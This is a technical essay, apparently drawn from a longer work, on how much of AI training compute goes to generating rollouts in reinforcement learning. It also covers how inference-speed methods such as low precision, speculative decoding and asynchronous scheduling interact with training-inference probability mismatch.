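Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had almost none of this ability. Such a model, trained on answers of up to 100,000 tokens, would gain nothing from generating a million. Cheaper tokens let its users reach the limit for less money, but the developer has to train on longer rollouts to raise it. If Tillman is right, the long answers in Ord's argument depend on generation during training as well as for customers.

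When a model extrapolates, cheaper tokens can directly raise the best available performance. In the example above, cutting the token price to a tenth would add five points on the same budget, and halving it would add 1.5. The strongest existing model could then do more for the same money without further training. Tillman therefore expects compute extrapolation to speed up the most impressive advances in AI. He believes labs began to master it only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields, most likely those where a model can tell whether it is making progress, such as maths and cybersecurity. He expects better handling of long contexts and larger teams of agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope.

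Cheaper tokens would change little for a lab that wants to solve one famous problem, because it can already afford to spend a great deal on it. They matter more when there are many problems. If each takes $100,000 of generation, a thousand cost $100 million, and a tenfold price cut reduces that to $10 million. The best single result may be no better than before, but the lab can afford many more of that standard, including results from experiments on how to build the next model.

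More spending also can't make an old model match a new one on every task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sees some reason to think that new models differ most from their predecessors when spending is high, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. To reach those scores, a developer still has to train a better model, however cheap tokens become.

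## How much of training compute is generation

Cheaper tokens speed up training only to the extent that training consists of generating tokens. Estimates of generation's share of training compute run from about 5% to more than 90%. Some estimates cover a single RL step, others a whole model or everything a lab does with its chips. Compute can also be measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations) or in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip occupied for one hour, however much work it does). The two units give very different shares for generation.

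### Arithmetic and chip time

For a model that uses *N* weights on each token, generating a token takes about 2*N* FLOP and training on it takes about 6*N*. In many recent models, *N* is far smaller than the total number of weights. Beam has 501.3 billion weights, but according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* it uses only 23.4 billion of them on each token. Generating a token therefore takes about 47 billion FLOP, and training on it takes about 140 billion. If a developer trains once on every token its model generates, generation makes up about a quarter of the total FLOP, whatever the model's size.

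Dividing arithmetic by utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the work achieves, gives chip time. If utilisation is, for illustration, 5% for generation and 30% for training, each token takes 2/0.05 = 40 units of chip time to generate and 6/0.30 = 20 units to train on. Generation is therefore 67% of the chip time, though it is only 25% of the arithmetic.

Developers also generate rollouts that they never train on. In Beam's RL run, Reflection discarded any rollout that ran past a deadline, and kept a group of attempts only if enough of them had finished. If a developer discards 60% of its rollouts, and the discarded ones are of average length, it generates 100 tokens for every 40 that it trains on. Generation then takes 200 units of arithmetic and training takes 240, but generation takes 4,000 units of chip time and training takes 800.

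| | Generation's share of arithmetic | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer trains on every rollout | 25% | 67% |
| Developer discards 60% of rollouts | 45% | 83% |

In general, if *k* is the fraction of generated tokens that the developer trains on, and *r* is the generator's utilisation divided by the trainer's, then

$$\text{generation's share of chip time} = \frac{1}{1 + 3kr}$$

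With no discards, generation takes more than half the chip time whenever the generator's utilisation is less than a third of the trainer's.

A trainer's utilization may be well below 30%, which lowers generation's share of chip time. Reflection measured 21% for Beam's pre-training once it was running steadily. In mid-training, it measured 13.7% with contexts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with contexts of 512,000. If generation stayed at 5% utilization, its share of chip time would fall from 67% to 58%, 48% and 34%, respectively. But generation also slows down on long texts, because the KV cache grows.

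Outside estimates of utilisation in RL are very uncertain. To convert arithmetic into dollars, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026, for Epoch AI) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training. For RL as a whole, its main text gives 5% to 20% and its appendix 1% to 10%. The same arithmetic takes twenty times as much chip time at 1% utilisation as at 20%.

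Chip time is the better unit for measuring the benefit of cheaper generation, because developers pay for chip time and have a limited supply of it. Counting arithmetic operations is still useful for comparing training runs on different hardware and for laws that set compute thresholds in FLOP.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Beam's run is towards the top of the range Gholipour and colleagues give for rollouts, from 49% to more than 90% of an RL step. Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 inference chips for each training chip, so 80% to 84% of the chips in the run were doing inference. At its largest, the system had 8,576 chips for inference and 1,920 for training, so 82% were for inference.

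Model size affects generation's share only indirectly. Doubling the active weights doubles the arithmetic needed both to generate a token and to train on it, so *N* cancels out of the formula above. Size raises generation's share only if it makes the generator less efficient relative to the trainer. This can happen, for example, because a larger model takes up more of each chip's memory and leaves less room for the KV caches of many simultaneous rollouts.

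Beam's mixture-of-experts design creates a further difficulty. Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token to only eight of them. When a chip generates text for a large batch of rollouts, it has to read nearly all the experts from memory, but each expert processes only about one token in 32. By Singh's calculation, an H100 needs around 295 simultaneous sequences to keep its arithmetic units busy with an ordinary model. It would need about 9,400 to use each of Beam's experts as fully.

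Reflection had about 110,000 rollouts in progress at once, or about 13 for each generating chip. It spread the experts over several chips, so each expert also received tokens from other chips' rollouts, which made up part of the shortfall in tokens per expert. This shortfall is much less of a problem for the trainer, which processes whole rollouts at once and so has plenty of tokens for each expert.

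Long outputs also reduce efficiency, because they enlarge the KV cache and because a few slow rollouts run longer than the rest. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour. In about a fifth of training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours.

How much those slow rollouts matter depends on the design of the system. Reflection let generation and training run continuously. If it had made its trainer wait for every rollout in a batch, it would have recorded those six hours as generation time, even with nearly all the chips idle. A 90% share in a system that waits is a share of elapsed time and may include a lot of waiting, so it isn't directly comparable to an 82% share in Beam's system, which is a share of the chips.

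Outputs don't have to keep getting longer during training, as R1-Zero's did. Reflection penalised Beam for every token it used, and the median response length varied by at most a third within each phase of the run. Ioannis Antonoglou, the company's technology chief, told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that if a team applies the penalty naively, the model learns not to solve the task, because giving up is the easiest way to save tokens. His remedy was much more RL, so a developer may generate more tokens in training to get a model that uses fewer when deployed.

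The generator has to read input as well as write output. An agent works in turns, and at each turn the generator reads the tool's latest output. After an update to the weights, it also has to reread the whole earlier conversation. For much of Beam's run, the generator processed more new input tokens than it generated, even though it could reuse stored results for over 94% of its input. This doesn't mean that reading took more than half the time, because reading uses a chip's arithmetic capacity much more fully than writing does. But a method that only speeds up writing would not reduce the part of the 82% that goes to reading.

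Chip-hours also leave out the CPUs that run the tools. In its launch post, which Marshall cites, Reflection reported using about 1.3 billion sandboxes (isolated computing environments in which the model practises), including those for evaluations and experiments. At its peak, this fleet had 883,006 virtual CPUs, or about 84 for every AI chip in the RL run. A rollout waiting for a tool still holds its place on the generator. Cheaper inference doesn't shorten that wait or lower the cost of the CPUs.

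### The whole training of one model

Generating rollouts can take up a large share of the RL stage and still be a small part of total training compute if that stage is small. In his December 2026 lecture, Lambert compared the chip time three developers spent on RL with the chip time they spent pre-training the same models. The table uses his figures for DeepSeek-R1 and Inkling 2 Small. For Beam, it uses the pre-training time in Reflection's own report.

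| Model | Pre-training, millions of GPU-hours | RL, millions of GPU-hours | RL divided by pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Beam (October 2026) | 3.2 | up to 7.1 | up to 2.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 | 0.44 | about 4 |

Lambert gives a ratio of more than 1.7 for Beam because he worked from Reflection's announcement that pre-training took less than four weeks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. The RL figure is less certain. Four weeks on 10,500 chips is 7.1 million GPU-hours, but 10,500 was the system's peak size. Reflection changed the number of training chips several times, so the true total was probably lower.

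The ratio of RL to pre-training chip time for Inkling 2 Small, a model with 594 billion weights of which 17 billion are active, depends partly on a guess about how many chips pre-training used. The RL run used 2,048 chips for nine days. Pre-training took less than three days, and Lambert estimated that it used about 1,500 chips. If it used 3,000, the ratio would be about 2. It is fairly safe to conclude that RL was the larger stage, because pre-training would have needed more than 6,000 chips to use as much chip time.

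A high ratio doesn't always mean a huge RL run. Inkling 2 Small's RL run was about a sixteenth the size of Beam's, but its ratio is higher because its pre-training used so little compute. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) attributes the model's gains to improvements at every stage, including "more efficient pre-training and a large, unified RL run".

These totals limit how much chip time more efficient generation could have saved. For R1, RL took 5% of the combined chip time. Even if DeepSeek's chips had done nothing but generate during RL, eliminating generation time would have cut the total by only 5%.

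Beam is very different. If inference took 82% of the chip time in RL, it took about 5.8 million of the 10.3 million GPU-hours that Reflection used for pre-training and RL together, or 56%. Including the 94 hours of mid-training lowers that share to 53% if Reflection used as many chips for mid-training as for pre-training. The RL system's average size matters more, because these figures assume it stayed at its peak size. If its average was below about 72% of the peak, inference took less than half the combined time, even without counting mid-training.

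Beam's training also involved generation during distillation, when the merged model learned from its two specialist teachers. It attempted tasks itself, with 4,096 rollouts per training step, and was corrected using the teachers' probabilities. The twelve main RL jobs produced more than 80 million rollouts. The total of more than 100 million also includes this distillation and some trial runs.

Measured in FLOP, Beam's RL run looks much smaller. Pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For RL, if the 1,920 training chips were busy for the full four weeks at 13.7% of their peak rate, as in the earlier stage of mid-training, they would have performed roughly 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the same tokens adds a third of that, which brings RL to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or less than 60% of pre-training.

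So the RL run took up to 2.2 times as much chip time as pre-training, but perhaps 0.6 times as much arithmetic. The arithmetic ratio would be about 0.9 if the training chips had matched the 21% utilization they reached in pre-training. Discarded rollouts and repeated reading would also raise it. By the same rough estimate, generating the tokens that Reflection trained on took only about a tenth of the combined arithmetic of pre-training and RL.

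### Everything else a lab does with its chips

The training run that produces a released model uses only a small part of a lab's research compute. Denain and Wu compared the cost of these final runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies.

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
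| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their R&D spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final runs from the amount of computation, using the utilisation rates above and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, so the results are rough. A single video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost. Without that family of models, the company's share falls to 12.2%.

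The figures, especially OpenAI's, also come from a time when RL was a smaller part of training. But an estimate of a tenth would have to be very wrong for the true share to be a majority, and the three companies are quite different in size.

The other 77% to 90% went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Producing synthetic data is all generation, and a small experimental RL run has much the same mix of generation and training as a large one, but a pre-training experiment involves almost no generation. Beam's 56% therefore can't simply be applied to a whole lab, because the lab's share of generation depends on how much of its research concerns RL.

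The best available estimate, a SemiAnalysis chart that Lambert reproduced from the news site OfficeChai, points to a very large shift from pre-training to post-training, which includes RL. Pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training's share rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates, and the last quarter hadn't ended when Lambert gave his lecture.

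If the labs' total compute grew more than 9.6-fold over the period, pre-training used more chips at the end than at the start, even though its share fell. Part of the drop comes from the 18 months OpenAI spent on a single base model, when it had less need for large new pre-training runs. Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI had since fixed its pre-training problems, and they expected it to make use of that. They also said that Anthropic, xAI and "especially Google" had gained a lot from larger pre-training runs. Google isn't in the chart, and its split may be quite different.

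If the chart and Dylan Patel's estimates are both right, most of the 55% for post-training goes to experiments rather than final RL runs. Patel, whose firm made the chart, put research at about 50% of labs' compute and the development of released models at only 10%. These add up to about 60%, close to the chart's total of 62% for pre-training and post-training.

Post-training isn't all generation, either. It includes updates to the weights, grading, and fine-tuning on stored examples. Applying the range of shares from single RL steps to the chart's final quarter gives a rough idea of the total:

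| Generation's share of post-training | Share of all compute | Share of research and training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 49% (lowest share that Gholipour and colleagues collected) | 27% | 43% |
| 67% (the illustration above) | 37% | 59% |
| 82% (Beam's RL system at its largest) | 45% | 73% |

Total generation passes half of research and training compute when generation makes up about 56% of post-training compute. Most of the measured RL systems are above that level, but fine-tuning and other work without rollouts would lower a lab's average. In early 2024, RL generation would have been at most about 7% of research and training compute, even if it had made up all of post-training.

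### Where the majority claim holds

People who say that most compute now goes to inference often include the chips that serve customers. If those chips count, the claim is very likely true for OpenAI and Anthropic. The chart leaves 38% of compute for everything other than pre-training and post-training, and Patel puts serving customers at about 40%. Adding the 27% to 45% used for generation in post-training brings inference to roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the total. But most of the evidence for this comes from one firm, and about half of that inference is customers using existing models.

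For training alone, the claim is well supported only for the RL stage, and only when compute is measured in chip time. It is probably true of the whole training of Beam and Inkling 2 Small, though only narrowly for Beam, and it was plainly false of R1. It is more likely than not true of research and training combined at OpenAI and Anthropic. If compute is measured in arithmetic operations instead, the claim is false in nearly all of these cases, because training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it.

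A developer estimating the benefit of cheaper inference to its research could reasonably start by assuming that generation takes 40% to 75% of its chip time. At 59%, even if generation took no chip time at all, the developer could do only about 2.4 times as much research and training with the same chips.

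## Whether inference savings survive when the output is training data

Rollouts and customer requests often run on the same software, but Gholipour and colleagues conclude that serving methods don't transfer to RL unchanged. RL requires text whose probabilities agree with those the trainer computes, from a model that changes throughout the run, whereas a customer just needs a good answer soon. A method can make tokens much cheaper and still slow down learning, or even cause the run to collapse.

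### How rollouts differ from customer requests

A model that serves customers can keep the same weights for months, while a generator in RL keeps receiving new ones. Each update makes the KV cache out of date, so the generator must either reprocess the text of every unfinished rollout or continue with the old cache. Sending the new weights also takes time. Less than 2% of the weights change at each step, so AReaL-DTE, one of the systems in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues, sends only the changes, which makes the transfer 6.8 to 7.6 times faster. *Reducing Rollout Bottlenecks in Reinforcement Learning with NVIDIA Dynamo* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a tool that also sends only the changes, in compressed form.

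If the trainer needs a complete batch, one slow rollout delays the whole training step, whereas a slow answer to a customer delays only that customer. Suppose four chips finish their shares of a batch after 5, 5, 6 and 20 minutes. Together they work for 36 of the 80 chip-minutes available, so they are idle more than half the time. NVIDIA warns that giving every chip the same number of requests doesn't prevent this, because the requests differ so much in length.

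Rollouts are easier to handle in other ways. The developer has the whole batch of tasks at the start of a step and can process them in any order. Tasks recur later in the run, so earlier attempts help predict how long the next ones will take. Many rollouts also begin with the same instructions or code, which the generator can process once and reuse.

The requirement that has caused the most trouble is that probabilities be accurate. A customer won't notice if the software gives a word a 20% chance when an exact calculation would give 21%, but the trainer uses these probabilities to decide how far to change the weights.

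### When generator and trainer disagree

The basic RL update assumes that the model being trained wrote the rollouts itself. If a slightly different model wrote them, some tokens appear too often in the batch and others too rarely. Developers correct for this with the importance ratio,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t)}{\mu(a_t)}$$

where *μ*(*aₜ*) is the probability that the generator recorded when it drew token *aₜ*, and *π*(*aₜ*) is the probability that the trainer's current model gives the same token after the same text. If the generator gave a token 20% and the trainer gives it 30%, the trainer's model would produce it 1.5 times as often, so the correction multiplies that token's effect on the weights by 1.5.

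The ratio can differ from 1 because of policy staleness. If the generator wrote a rollout with version 100 of the weights and the trainer has reached version 108, the rollout has a lag of 8. The ratio can also differ from 1 when the weights are identical, because the two programs carry out the same calculation differently. This is training-inference mismatch. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* separates the two effects:

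$$\rho_t = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)}}_{\text{staleness}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)}{\mu(a_t)}}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

Here *π*₍old₎ is the probability the trainer's software would have calculated with the generator's older weights. If it was 21% in the example above, the mismatch factor is 0.21/0.20 = 1.05 and the staleness factor is 0.30/0.21 = 1.43, and their product is 1.5. A developer needs *π*₍old₎ to separate the two factors, but the trainer may no longer have the old weights when a delayed rollout arrives. The developer therefore has to store old versions, run a separate copy of the old model, or use an approximation.

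Mismatch comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the mismatch to differences between kernels, the low-level routines that do a chip's arithmetic. Generation and training software use different kernels, and even the same kernel may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

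The effect is usually tiny. The same paper compares the probabilities that the two programs gave to each word when Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, began an answer with "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The probabilities were nearly the same for most words. But where the generator wrote "that", the trainer's software gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break, so it would have written a different sentence with the same weights.

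*Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai et al., 2026) describes the mismatch between trainer and generator as a hidden gap that compounds over rollouts with many turns. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the ratio of the trainer's probability to the generator's also multiplies across tokens. If the trainer gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the generator does, the ratio for a rollout of *n* tokens is 1.001ⁿ. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If they are independent and typically about 1% per token, the ratio for the whole rollout is typically off by a factor of about *e* to the power 0.01√*n*.

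| Tokens generated | Every token 0.1% too high | Random errors of about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | about 22,000 | 2.7 |
| 30,000 | about 10 trillion | 5.7 |

A batch in which one rollout counts 22,000 times as much as another is useless for training. Most developers therefore correct each token separately and limit extreme ratios. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed capping the ratio at a fixed value, and several open-source RL libraries, including verl, SkyRL and OpenRLHF, have adopted the method. The cap keeps any one token from dominating the update but leaves part of the error uncorrected.

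### Low-precision generation

Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data a chip has to read from memory. If the chip spends all its time reading weights and cache, this doubles its speed at a given batch size. The memory saved also leaves room for a larger batch.

Coarser rounding is risky because it changes the probability of every token, and by more than adding numbers in a different order would. Customers may get slightly worse answers, but in RL the model generating the text differs throughout the run from the one being trained. Even 16-bit generation can be too coarse. In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) found that in a setup that generated text with 16-bit numbers and calculated updates with 32-bit ones, the loss of precision prevented training from converging.

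Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, attribute most of the instability to drift, a bias that persists from step to step. Suppose the trainer's model gives words A and B equal chances, but the generator picks A 60% of the time. Both words lead to equally good answers, each with an advantage of +1, so there is nothing to learn from the choice. Picking A raises A's score by 0.5, and picking B lowers it by 0.5. On average, A's score rises by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 each time. If the generator had picked the words equally often, these changes would have cancelled out.

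Their remedy, score centring, calculates this average push and subtracts it. They tested it on models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion weights. With low-precision numbers, it matched or beat corrections based on the importance ratio, and its advantage grew as the mismatch grew. This is encouraging for low-precision generation, though frontier models are much larger.

### Speculative decoding and old rollouts

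Speculative decoding, the draft-model method that Iso and colleagues tested, is safer because it leaves the generator's output probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, it doesn't correct any mismatch between those probabilities and the trainer's.

The saving depends on how often the main model accepts the draft model's proposals. If it accepts each proposed token with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the draft contains *k* tokens, one pass of the model yields on average

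$$\frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

tokens. With four proposals and an acceptance rate of 80%, that is 3.4 tokens. At 50% it is only 1.9. A draft model for a customer service can be trained once. In RL, the main model keeps changing, and an old draft model gradually becomes worse at predicting it. The output stays correct, but the speed-up shrinks.

Developers can update the draft model during the run, or propose text from earlier rollouts instead of using a draft model. When a task comes up again, the model often repeats steps from its previous attempts, and looking them up takes almost no arithmetic. Gholipour and colleagues place RhymeRL and SPEC-RL, among other systems, in the wider family of speculative methods for RL. Reuse works best when a run returns to the same tasks and the model hasn't changed much in between. Developers also have to check the old text strictly, because if the model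 accepts old passages more readily than its new probabilities justify, the rollouts become a mixture of old and new behaviour and the method loses its main advantage.

TLT, another method in the survey, makes the whole run 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast by using chips that have finished their short rollouts to improve the draft model. BubbleSpec also uses this idle time, and raises throughput by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. Both need idle chips, so they help less when a developer has already removed most of the idle time with better scheduling.

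### Scheduling for long rollouts

*APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids waiting for slow rollouts by starting more than each training step needs. In the main setup, a step needs eight rollouts for each of 32 tasks, or 256 in all. The generator starts 512 and stops as soon as enough have finished. It saves the unfinished rollouts, and the updated model continues them in the next step before starting new ones.

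The tests used models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights on a machine with eight AMD chips. The generator produced 24% to 44% more tokens per second with GRPO, but only 8% to 11% more with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. These figures are for rollouts alone. If rollouts take 90% of the time, which is typical according to the paper, 44% faster generation makes the whole run 1.38 times as fast, and 8% makes it 1.07 times as fast.

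The drawback is that a single rollout can mix tokens from old and new versions of the model. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from older weights, so one version might begin a proof and a later one finish it. Accuracy on the AIME maths competition mostly tracked that of ordinary training, and was sometimes 7 to 8 percent higher at the end. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the mixture makes the rollouts more varied. But no rollout in their tests spanned more than five versions, and they leave open what would happen with more. Rollouts from a coding agent that works for hours might span many more.

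SortedRL groups rollouts by length so that short ones don't wait for long ones. Gholipour and colleagues list its gain as 3.9% to 18.4% better results from the same amount of data, which is a gain in learning rather than speed. RollPacker uses predicted rollout lengths and makes the whole run 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast on up to 128 chips.

Any such method can change what the model learns from. If the trainer takes whichever rollouts finish first, its early batches contain too many short ones, which tend to come from easier tasks. MiniMax addressed this with "windowed-FIFO" (first in, first out) scheduling, which *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) lists among the features of Forge, the company's RL system. The trainer can take finished rollouts out of order, but only within a window of the oldest requests, so it can't get far ahead of long rollouts that are still running.

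### Asynchronous training

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a review of 16 open-source RL libraries, describes two ways to arrange the chips. The same chips can switch between generating and training, or the developer can give each job its own chips. Separate chips don't help much if each group still has to wait for the other. In asynchronous RL, both groups run at the same time, so neither has to wait, but some of the training data is then stale because it was generated with older weights.

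Overlapping generation and training can at most double the speed of a system with separate chips for each. If generation takes 60 minutes and training takes 40, a step takes 100 minutes when they run in turn and 60 when they overlap, a speed-up of 1.67 times. If each takes 50 minutes, the speed-up reaches the maximum of 2. The survey reports larger gains, with 2.77 times the throughput for AReaL and training steps 10.7 times as fast for LlamaRL on a model with 405 billion weights. These gains must also come from other changes, such as no longer waiting for slow rollouts or dividing the chips better between the two jobs.

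The developer still has to decide when to give the generator new weights. The simplest way is to wait until all current rollouts have finished, but this brings back the delay caused by the slowest one. The PipelineRL design replaces the weights while rollouts are under way, as Reflection did for Beam. This keeps the generator busy, and its latest tokens come from recent weights, but a long rollout then contains tokens from several versions of the weights, and the trainer has to account for each version.

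According to the blog post *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, nearly all the leading developers of open-weight models now use asynchronous RL, each with its own fixes for staleness and mismatch. The post argues that none of these fixes is reliable when rollouts are many model versions old. It favours correcting whole rollouts over single tokens, because token-level corrections become inconsistent at high lag. The multiplication table above shows why developers have been reluctant to correct whole rollouts.

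### What mismatch does to training

Staleness and mismatch usually occur together, along with poor settings and flawed rewards, so it is hard to tell which caused a run to fail. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* isolates mismatch with VeXact, a generator built to match the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. The researchers trained the same models with VeXact and with vLLM, a widely used inference program, and changed nothing else.

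The experiment used 64 H100 chips to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, on maths problems. With vLLM, the model improved at first, but after step 280 its average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and the AIME score to 0.534. Old weights in the generator did not cause the decline with vLLM, because each batch of rollouts was used for only one update.

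They also trained a model with 1.7 billion weights using GRPO. When the trainer's and generator's probabilities matched, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM as the generator, the reward fell to about 0.4 when the trainer used vLLM's recorded probabilities. When the trainer instead recalculated the probabilities with its own software, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665.

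The run that used the generator's own record also failed, because the trainer still used its own software to work out which way to change each weight. A change that makes a good token more likely by the trainer's calculation may make it less likely by the generator's. The model was therefore partly learning to do well in the trainer's software, which doesn't write the rollouts. On a simpler set of maths problems, the probability of 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way over the first ten steps with vLLM, and none did with VeXact.

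Developers may not notice the problem in time. In the run with recalculated probabilities, the standard measures of how far the model had moved stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

Other developers have seen similar failures. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, by the teams behind vLLM and the training program TorchTitan, reports that unmatched kernels lowered the reward of a small Qwen model within 100 steps. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a run by the AI company Fireworks on GLM-5.2, a much larger model. To protect the run, the trainer ignored tokens whose ratio went outside set limits. This excluded about 45% of all tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. In a run with exactly matching probabilities, the trainer ignored no tokens and the run stayed stable.

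Ignoring 45% of tokens could cancel most of a gain in speed even if the training run didn't fail. If every token were equally useful, the developer would have to generate 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as many for the model to learn the same amount, so generation would have to be about 1.8 times as fast to break even.

Corrections can work well. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* finds that capping the ratio for individual tokens and rejecting rollouts whose total mismatch is too large keeps training close to the VeXact run. But the developer still pays to generate the rejected rollouts, and must largely guess where to set the limits without an exact run for comparison. All of these experiments used maths problems, where rollouts are short compared with those of agents that work through hundreds of steps.

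### Matching kernels and old rollouts

In *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) present REINFORCE Zero, a method from NVIDIA and the company Inferact that removes the mismatch before correcting for staleness. The generator and trainer use kernels that give identical results, so the importance ratio reflects only staleness. The method then multiplies each token's update by this ratio, without using caps or rejecting rollouts.

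In their account, this works because the two errors behave differently. Staleness changes smoothly as the trainer makes small updates, and the ratio corrects for it well, whereas mismatch fluctuates from token to token and persists despite the correction. Many of the caps and filters in asynchronous RL may therefore have been treating a numerical problem as if old data had caused it.

REINFORCE Zero trained stably for 20,000 updates. In maths training it used rollouts that were 2 or 8 versions old, and on tool-use tasks it still learned from rollouts that were 64 versions old. This is strong evidence that some methods can cope with high lag, although a lag of 64 versions matters less when each update is small. It is also evidence that token-level corrections can work at high lag once the probabilities match.

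Asynchronous training with this method completed training steps 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training. Both used matching kernels, so the comparison measures the benefit of running the two stages at once but excludes the slowdown from matching the kernels. In an earlier test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, matching them reduced rollout throughput by 8.7%, which makes each rollout take about 9.5% longer. If rollouts make up 70% of a synchronous run, matching makes the whole run 6.7% longer. Asynchronous training would then be about 2.25 times as fast as synchronous training with the faster, unmatched kernels. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different experiments.

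| Method | Reported gain | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| APRIL | 1.08 to 1.44 times | Tokens per second in rollouts |
| Iso and colleagues' draft model | 1.54 and 1.77 times | Generation time |
| The same draft model | 1.35 and 1.41 times | Whole training step |
| TLT | 1.7 to 2.1 times | Whole run |
| RollPacker | 2.03 to 2.56 times | Whole run |
| REINFORCE Zero | 2.40 times | Training steps, both sides with matching kernels |

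In September, Marek and Ryabinin called it impractical to eliminate mismatch completely, because doing so makes rollouts less efficient. But an 8.7% slowdown is hardly prohibitive when the run might otherwise collapse. Shen and colleagues have since matched the kernels for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, keeping rollout steps within 10% of the fast version's time, and for Kimi K3.1 on the day of its release. They have also written instructions that let a coding agent match the kernels for each new model, which removes much of the engineering work.

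Marek and Ryabinin's objection is stronger for low-precision generation, because to match an 8-bit generator exactly, the trainer would have to reproduce its coarse rounding as well. A developer may therefore have to choose between the cheapest tokens, which need a correction such as score centring, and slightly more expensive ones that need no correction for mismatch. The better choice depends on how much the coarser rounding saves and how well the correction works on large models.

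### Practice at 10,000 chips

MiniMax's M1 model took three weeks of RL on 512 chips in 2025, and the company has since made its system far larger. *Forge V2.0* (MiniMax, 4 December 2026) describes RL on the scale of three trillion weights, a context of one million tokens and a cluster of 10,000 accelerators. MiniMax used the system for M4, which it calls the strongest open-weight model for coding, long agent tasks and multimodal reasoning. It says large-scale RL was the main way it turned extra compute into capability.

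MiniMax's *Forge*, which covers the previous version of the system, describes a conflict between throughput, stability and the freedom to train many kinds of agent. The easiest way to raise throughput is to let rollouts finish in any order and train on them immediately, but this can make training unstable. Supporting many kinds of agent makes rollout lengths even less predictable. The first version of Forge therefore used asynchronous scheduling that took the mix of training data into account, and heavily optimised both training and inference.

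Long contexts make small errors more serious. If a model wrote all of a million-token rollout, random errors of 1% per token would typically put the ratio for the whole rollout off by a factor of 22,000. In practice, much of such a context is tool output, which doesn't count towards the ratio. Even so, a developer at this scale can tolerate little of the uncorrected error that small maths runs can withstand.

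MiniMax's success is good evidence that a developer can run RL with very large models and long rollouts. It is weaker evidence about the savings from any one method, since a model can improve through more chips, better tasks or a better base model, as well as through more efficient generation.

### Faster rollouts and faster learning

Gholipour and colleagues propose comparing methods by the chip-hours a run needs to reach a fixed level of quality. Suppose a method doubles the number of training steps per hour, but the model needs 30% more steps to reach the same score because the rollouts are older. The run then reaches that score 2/1.3 ≈ 1.54 times as fast. If the model never reaches that score, the method has saved nothing.

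Few researchers report enough to make this calculation. Of the 80 methods that the survey compares, only 12 have reported gains both in how efficiently rollouts run and in how much work the model needs in order to learn. One of them, GRESO, skips tasks that are unlikely to teach the model anything. It cuts the number of rollouts by a factor of 3.35, but the rollout stage is only 2.4 times as fast and training as a whole only 2.0 times as fast.

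The other 68 methods may still work. A method that speeds up generation and leaves learning unchanged keeps its full benefit, even though its only reported gain is in generation. Researchers report that several systems in the survey's main table preserved the model's final quality. But where they don't report quality after equal chip time, nobody can tell how much of the speed-up turned into faster learning.

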